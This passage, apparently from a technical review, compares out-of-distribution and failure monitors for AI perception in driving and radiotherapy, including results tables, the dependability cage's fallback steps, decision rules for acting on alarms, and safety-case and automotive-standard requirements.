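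ThirdEye, one of the monitors in the comparison, uses attention maps, which show how much each part of an image affects the steering. The others measure uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network trained from different random starting weights, and the score is how much their outputs disagree. With three copies, the score is low for steering angles of 2°, 3° and 2° and high for −6°, 2° and 9°. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off.

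The table gives recall and precision in percent, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before each failure.

| Monitor | Extreme conditions: recall / precision | Milder weather: recall / precision | Faulty networks, sunny: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 |
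| Ensemble of 10 | 100 / 42 | 92 / 96 | 95 / 100 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 |

SelfOracle did well in extreme conditions but missed 43% of the failures on sunny roads. Its recall there was 82% one second before the failure, 49% at two seconds and 41% at three. This is probably because the camera's view becomes unusual only once the car has started to drift off its normal path, which leaves little time to react. The ensemble of ten still caught 87% of these failures three seconds ahead.

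The ensembles' advantage is less clear than it looks in the table. Their members appear to have been newly trained, reliable networks run on images recorded while the faulty networks were driving. If so, the score measured how much the reliable networks disagreed about the view, not how uncertain the faulty network was. The precision figures also come from only one ordinary drive per group, and Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the threshold that gave it the best results.

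An ensemble's running time depends on the network that the monitor has to check. For small steering networks, an ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of fifty took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. Running ten copies of SynBoost's much slower segmentation network in turn would take more than 12 seconds per image.

A monitor can also learn from recorded errors. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trains a second network to predict a steering network's error. The second network predicted the error better from saliency maps, which are similar to attention maps, than from camera images. This fits the results for faulty networks, because saliency maps, unlike camera images, depend on how the steering network processes its input.

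The same monitor can perform very differently when tests measure only whether it detects unusual conditions. *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Jhong and colleagues, 2024) tested SelfOracle in another simulator, CARLA, without measuring driving errors. Its F1 was 0.88 in rain and 0.89 in snow, but about 0.60 at night, in fog and with three kinds of image blur. Half the test images were unusual, so flagging every image would have given an F1 of 0.67. These scores give little reason to expect the 95% recall that SelfOracle had for failures in extreme conditions, although the two simulators and the training images also differed.

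### Errors on recorded drives

Researchers can compare a monitor's scores with a network's errors on labelled recordings of real roads. Henriksson and colleagues did this for three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, using the Mahalanobis distance described earlier. They also set an example requirement that the monitor should reject enough pixels to keep the error at or below 15%, while accepting at least half of all pixels. They define the error as one minus the fraction of the total area covered by the predicted and correct regions where the two overlap.

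The table gives the range across the three networks. The images in KITTI-360 and A2D2 show German streets, and those in this part of BDD100K (Berkeley DeepDrive) show American ones.

| Dataset | AUROC | Pixels accepted at 15% error |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, validation | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.61–0.73 | 0.06–0.6% |

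The monitor worked best on Cityscapes, where the networks nearly met the error limit without it. On the American streets the networks made far more errors and the monitor was worse at finding them, so meeting the limit meant rejecting more than 99% of the pixels. For one network, stricter rejection raised the error on several datasets, because the monitor removed correct pixels faster than wrong ones. These results are somewhat optimistic, since Henriksson and colleagues fitted the range of thresholds to each test image, which they acknowledge a car could not do. Differences in labelling rules between the datasets may explain some of the errors.

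In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) found that unusual internal features can be almost useless for predicting planning errors. They examined VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They fitted a statistical model to VAD's internal features on the training images and scored new frames by how improbable their features were. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's over three seconds, or if it caused a collision that the human's path avoided.

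This happened in 1,606 of 5,119 frames. The score had an AUROC of 0.50 with features from the front camera and 0.53 with features from VAD's bird's-eye view of the scene, which is close to guessing. A monitor trained on labelled failures reached 0.90 using only the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". Adding VAD's internal planning features did not improve this result.

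The same kind of score worked better for LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes. Scores of this kind detected frames with lanes more than half a metre out of place with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73, compared with 0.825 for a trained monitor that used only the predicted lanes. The best unusualness score flagged 16% of frames at its chosen threshold, and removing them lowered the average error only from 0.50 to 0.47 metres.

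The trained monitors had an advantage because Advani and colleagues tested them on the kinds of failure they had learned from. The test and training frames also came from the same datasets, so many of the errors probably occurred on fairly ordinary input. A test with lost cargo or a new camera might favour the unusualness score.

High scores for predicting errors can also be misleading. The driving command alone predicted when VAD's path would point in the wrong direction with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. A monitor that flags every turn would score well overall but would not distinguish safe turns from dangerous ones.

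### GAN scores and another network's errors

Some GAN-based detectors have been tested this way. Xia and colleagues compared SynthCP's output with another network's errors on Cityscapes street scenes and on scans of pancreatic tumours. Regenerating the image helped only slightly on the street scenes, as described earlier. On the scans, predicted and actual Dice scores had a correlation of 0.61, so the predictions account for about 37% of the variation in actual scores between patients.

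SynthCP can respond to errors on ordinary images because it regenerates the scene from the vision system's labels. If the vision system labels a pedestrian as road, the pedestrian is missing from the regenerated scene. AnoGAN, f-AnoGAN and GANomaly receive only the original image, so they give it the same score whether the vision system is right or wrong. They can predict errors only to the extent that unusual images cause them.

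The original experiments tested those three detectors on finding disease, concealed weapons or unfamiliar classes, without a second network whose errors the score could predict. Habib and colleagues' test of GANomaly on street scenes also had no second network. Woodland and colleagues' StyleGAN2 experiment with needles and ascites did not compare the scores with the quality of liver outlines. Their 2024 study made that comparison, but its detectors used distances between the liver network's internal features, not a GAN.

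f-AnoGAN could undergo a similar test. Researchers would run it on the same scans as a liver network, count every outline with a Dice score below 0.80 as an error, and compute the AUROC of f-AnoGAN's score for finding those errors. They should include the liver network's own class probabilities as a comparison, since the largest class probability did nearly as well as SynthCP on Cityscapes without any extra network.

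## What a deployed system needs around the detector

An alarm prevents harm only if something else in the system responds to it in time. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), most studies of monitors for machine-learned perception do not cover what happens after an alarm is raised. A car or a hospital also needs a rule for acting on the alarm, a fallback, a record of what happened and someone to review it.

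### The dependability cage

The dependability cage is a monitoring architecture for automated vehicles. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) describes a version in which two monitors watch the part of the car that interprets sensor data. The function monitor compares several AI models, each of which lists the objects around the car. If one model's list differs too much from the others, the car ignores that model. The anomaly monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. The car needs both monitors because, if an object such as a sleigh was missing from the training data, several models may misidentify it in the same way.

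An alarm from the anomaly monitor sets off these steps:

1. The car switches from AI perception to a simpler system that uses no AI. This system groups the distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR) into clusters and fits shapes to them, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians.
2. If the problem is too serious for that, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop.
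3. The car saves its sensor data so that engineers can use it for testing and retraining.
4. If the car can't resolve the problem, a remote operator takes over responsibility. The operator can change the driving mode, stop the car, drive it remotely or send someone to it. The car gets control back only after the operator confirms that the problem is solved.

The anomaly monitor took longer to build than its counterpart. Researchers had already evaluated the other monitor on a prototype highway pilot with data from German roads when *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) proposed an autoencoder for the anomaly monitor. Habib and colleagues also tried GANomaly in this role. The delivery project in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) had not implemented an anomaly monitor, so it used the cage without one. Aslam and colleagues report having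 now tested both monitors in vehicles.

### A hospital workflow

Woodland and colleagues propose running an OOD detector beside a network that outlines organs for radiotherapy. They don't specify the workflow, but in a simple one, the network could outline the liver while the detector scores the scan. If the score is below the threshold, a physician would check and edit the outline as usual. If it is above, the software would warn the physician, who would outline the liver by hand. The hospital would store the scan, the score and both outlines, and a medical physicist would review the cases every month.

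### Deciding whether to act

The decision rule has to weigh the harm that a fallback prevents against the harm it causes. Suppose an alarm is correct with probability p, and ignoring a correct alarm causes an average harm H. If the fallback prevents all of H but causes harm F each time, it is worth using when

p × H > F

At a precision of 8%, as in the earlier hospital example, F must be less than 8% of H. Asking a physician to look more closely probably meets this condition. An emergency stop on a motorway may not, because the car behind could crash into the stopping car. A driving system can therefore respond in stages, slowing down at a moderate score and stopping only at a high score or when a second sensor confirms the problem.

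H also depends on the situation. Ferreira and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what a car does, but missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic. They describe research in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. It should keep working under a black ceiling, but a detector that scores the whole image might stop it.

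A late alarm can be as useless as a miss. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If a box lies 20 metres ahead, the car has 0.57 seconds in which to detect it and start braking. Waiting for ten frames to agree would reduce false alarms, but at 30 frames per second it would take 0.33 seconds of that time.

### When the fallback is dangerous

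The most common fallback is a simpler controller that doesn't rely on the faulty perception. Ferreira and colleagues note that such controllers are hard to design for systems that depend on cameras, so many systems either hand control to a human or brake. Handing over is hazardous when the human must react quickly, because even a remote operator needs time to understand the scene. Emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

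The cage's LiDAR system lets the car keep driving, but with less information. After a false alarm, the car gives up perception that was working and relies on rules about size and shape. A person pushing a bicycle, for example, may fit neither a rectangle nor a cylinder well. If the score hovers around the threshold, the car could switch between the two systems every few frames. A designer can prevent this by having the car switch to the fallback at a score of 0.6, say, and return only after the score has stayed below 0.4 for five seconds.

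Some monitors instead try to repair the image, removing fog or noise from a camera frame and running the vision system again. This may help the system recognize a car in bad weather, but a network whose 19 classes don't include sleighs can't name a sleigh even in a cleaner image. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise that the response to a new kind of object should not depend on a better prediction.

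Hodge and colleagues describe newer systems that choose a fallback while the robot is running. One of them, FORTRESS, uses large pretrained models to generate fallback plans and accepts a plan only if it avoids known failure states. This makes the fallback more flexible, but developers have to show that the pretrained models are reliable too.

In the hospital, the fallback is manual outlining, which is slow rather than physically dangerous. Woodland and colleagues note that it delays treatment and that researchers have linked such delays to lower survival. Manual outlining is also incompatible with treatments that need frequent new scans to follow changes in the patient's anatomy. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 99 of 990 ordinary scans. If each false alarm took 15 minutes of a physician's time, the total would be about 25 hours. If an alarm comes late, staff may also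 have to redo a treatment plan based on the wrong outline, and they can't undo a dose the patient has already received.

### What the record leaves out

Saving all sensor data is impractical for a fleet of cars. The sensors in one project that Aslam and colleagues cite produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, or 3.3 terabytes per 100 kilometres. Saving data only after an alarm reduces the volume, but false alarms limit the reduction. With 36 false alarms an hour, as in the earlier camera example, a car that saves 30 seconds of data for each one stores 18 minutes of every hour.

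More seriously, an anomaly that the detector misses doesn't trigger a recording. If engineers retrain the vision system only on flagged scenes, it improves on the kinds of scenes the detector already catches and may keep failing on others. The cage partly avoids this because disagreement between its AI models also starts a recording, but it still doesn't record scenes where the models agree on a wrong answer and the anomaly monitor misses the problem.

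Engineers can estimate how many errors the detector misses by saving and labeling a random sample of unflagged frames. If they label 300 independent frames and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged frames is below 1%. A hospital can find misses more easily, because physicians check the unflagged scans too. When a physician makes a large correction to an outline that the detector didn't flag, staff can investigate it as a miss.

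The review should also look for slow changes. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with plants gradually growing around a farm robot. Gradual change may never push a single image's score over the threshold, so reviewers have to compare scores over weeks or months. If the environment has changed permanently, developers may need to retrain the detector as well as the vision system.

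### Alarm fatigue and trust in silence

Woodland and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms could cause alarm fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to warnings. Hodge and colleagues expect too many false alarms to make operators distrust a detector. Woodland and colleagues also warn that a clinician may assume an outline is correct because the detector didn't flag it. These concerns are reasonable, but neither paper measured how clinicians or drivers respond.

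A detector can make the workflow less safe if physicians check outlines less carefully when it gives no warning. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, an excellent OOD detector flagged only 60 of the 357 bad outlines. Suppose physicians would catch 90% of bad outlines without a detector, missing about 36. With the detector, they catch all 60 flagged outlines but only 80% of the other 297, so they miss about 59.

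In this example, the benefit disappears once the physicians' success on unflagged scans falls from 90% to 88%. A hospital would have to measure that change with its own staff, since it can't be measured by testing the detector alone. The software also should not mark unflagged outlines as "checked", because the detector processes only the scan.

### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The conditions it covers are called the operational design domain. A car designed for European roads, for example, may not have been trained on Chinese traffic signs. Hodge and colleagues see OOD detection as a way to notice when a system has left this domain and the argument no longer applies.

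A useful claim has to cover the whole response. Developers might claim that the monitor and fallback together prevent 75% of the collisions that perception errors would otherwise cause. If the monitor detects 90% of those errors, 95% of its alarms come early enough, and the fallback then succeeds 90% of the time, the system prevents

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 77%

of the collisions. The 90% detection rate alone would make the system look considerably safer than it is. Developers also need to count the collisions that unnecessary braking causes.

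Hodge and colleagues criticize papers that treat recall or accuracy as a safety level, because even a 1% failure rate could lead to serious hazards. They also note that very few papers report running times, and even fewer report worst-case times. A monitor that usually takes 20 milliseconds but sometimes takes two seconds could miss the deadline in the boxed example.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing the monitor inside the whole system. In a simulator, developers can run the same scenario with and without the monitor to measure how much safety it adds, what hazard remains and how often it interrupts the system needlessly. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests on separate images had missed. They also describe a taxiing aircraft with four kinds of monitor, one of which reconstructs the camera image. In experiments, this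 system prevented every case in which the neural network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. Braking is a more suitable fallback for a taxiing aircraft than for a car on a busy motorway.

### Shared training data

Training the detector and the vision model on the same images is partly intentional, because the detector is supposed to flag whatever is missing from the vision model's training data. If no training image contains a sleigh, sleighs are new to both networks, and the detector's alarm is useful.

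Because the vision model and the detector share training data, the detector can miss failures caused by errors in that data. Suppose many night images show pedestrians in dark clothes whom the annotators overlooked and labelled as road. The vision model learns to classify these pedestrians as road, and the detector learns to treat such images as normal. Test images from the same collection probably have the same wrong labels, so the test results may not reveal the mistake.

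Multiplying the vision model's failure rate by the detector's in a safety case underestimates the risk if the two tend to fail on the same images. Suppose the vision model is wrong on 1% of images and the detector misses 10% of unusual images. If the failures were independent, errors would go undetected on 0.1% of images. But if the detector misses 60% of the images that the vision model gets wrong, the rate is 0.6%.

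Ferreira and colleagues raise a different concern, that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. An autoencoder may then reconstruct an image well even though the vision model fails on it.

A different sensor provides more independent evidence. For example, a system can use LiDAR to check whether the surfaces in a segmented image have plausible shapes and positions. Ferreira and colleagues consider such checks powerful, but mainly for geometric tasks. LiDAR can detect an object on the road, but it can't provide purely visual information such as the meaning of a traffic sign.

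### SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learned part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system. SMIRK detects pedestrians with YOLO, a fast object-detection network, and brakes to avoid them. It runs in an industry-grade simulator, and both the software and its safety case are open for reuse. According to Hodge and colleagues, SMIRK's OOD monitor is an autoencoder that uses mean squared reconstruction error as its score. They add that such scores are less accurate near the boundary of the ordinary data.

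Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a process from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment, and produce 34 pieces of evidence in total. AMLAS requires that the data for the final verification not influence training in any way. This would rule out choosing a threshold on the final test images, as several experiments described earlier did.

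The safety case was large even though SMIRK operates under deliberately minimal conditions. Borg and colleagues also found that simulated training data limits the validity of negative examples in particular, such as objects that are not pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects its designers put in it, so it is a weak test of how an autoencoder handles unforeseen ones. The published case is a useful model for organizing evidence, but it does not establish that the same monitor would work on a real road.

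### What the automotive standards ask for

For road vehicles, the standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A second standard, ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. If a network mislabels a box as "road", the error falls under SOTIF, because neither the hardware nor the software has broken down.

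As Borg and colleagues describe it, the SOTIF process starts from requirements and a risk analysis. Developers look for conditions that could trigger each unacceptable risk and change the system if its expected response to them is inadequate. They then verify that it handles the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The process ends when the remaining risk is small enough to accept. It does not cover deliberate attacks.

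An OOD detector could reduce a known risk and help find unknown scenarios during test drives. But adding one doesn't satisfy SOTIF by itself, because the standard sets high-level requirements and leaves developers to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Borg and colleagues also mention ISO 8800, on AI in road vehicles, as a standard that future safety cases would have to address.

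Aslam and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume complete, well-defined requirements, which a learned vision system doesn't have. Engineers can require a car to detect pedestrians, but they can't write down which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. In their view, the industry still has no standard procedure for arguing that AI perception is safe.

### What the 2025 reviews conclude

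Ferreira and colleagues conclude that current research doesn't settle which detection methods work best. Studies use different tests and sometimes contradict each other, and several methods that did well in their original papers performed poorly in a later comparison. AnoGAN, f-AnoGAN and GANomaly examine only the input image. Ferreira and colleagues consider such monitors effective when developers have clearly defined the operating conditions and the vision model is reliably free of errors within them. Otherwise, they recommend a monitor tailored to the particular vision model.

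Hodge and colleagues consider OOD detection vital for autonomous systems, but say other monitors should also check the sensors, the flow of data and the vision model's outputs. They note that researchers have done little work on verifying OOD detectors in safety-critical fields. They also consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, although ensembles did well in the simulated driving comparison described earlier.

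Both reviews call for common benchmarks and more research on how perception errors affect the whole system. Ferreira and colleagues describe the question of system-level effects as unsolved, which leaves certification without a firm basis.

### Evidence of deployment

Neither review describes a GAN detector in routine use as a safety monitor, and there appears to be no published account of one in a hospital or on public roads.

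In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, Chen and Wang (2025) worked with Volvo Cars on another kind of OOD monitor, which measures distances between an object detector's internal features. The object detector generally performed worse as the distance from its training data increased. They tested the monitor only with simulated street scenes and left real driving to future work.
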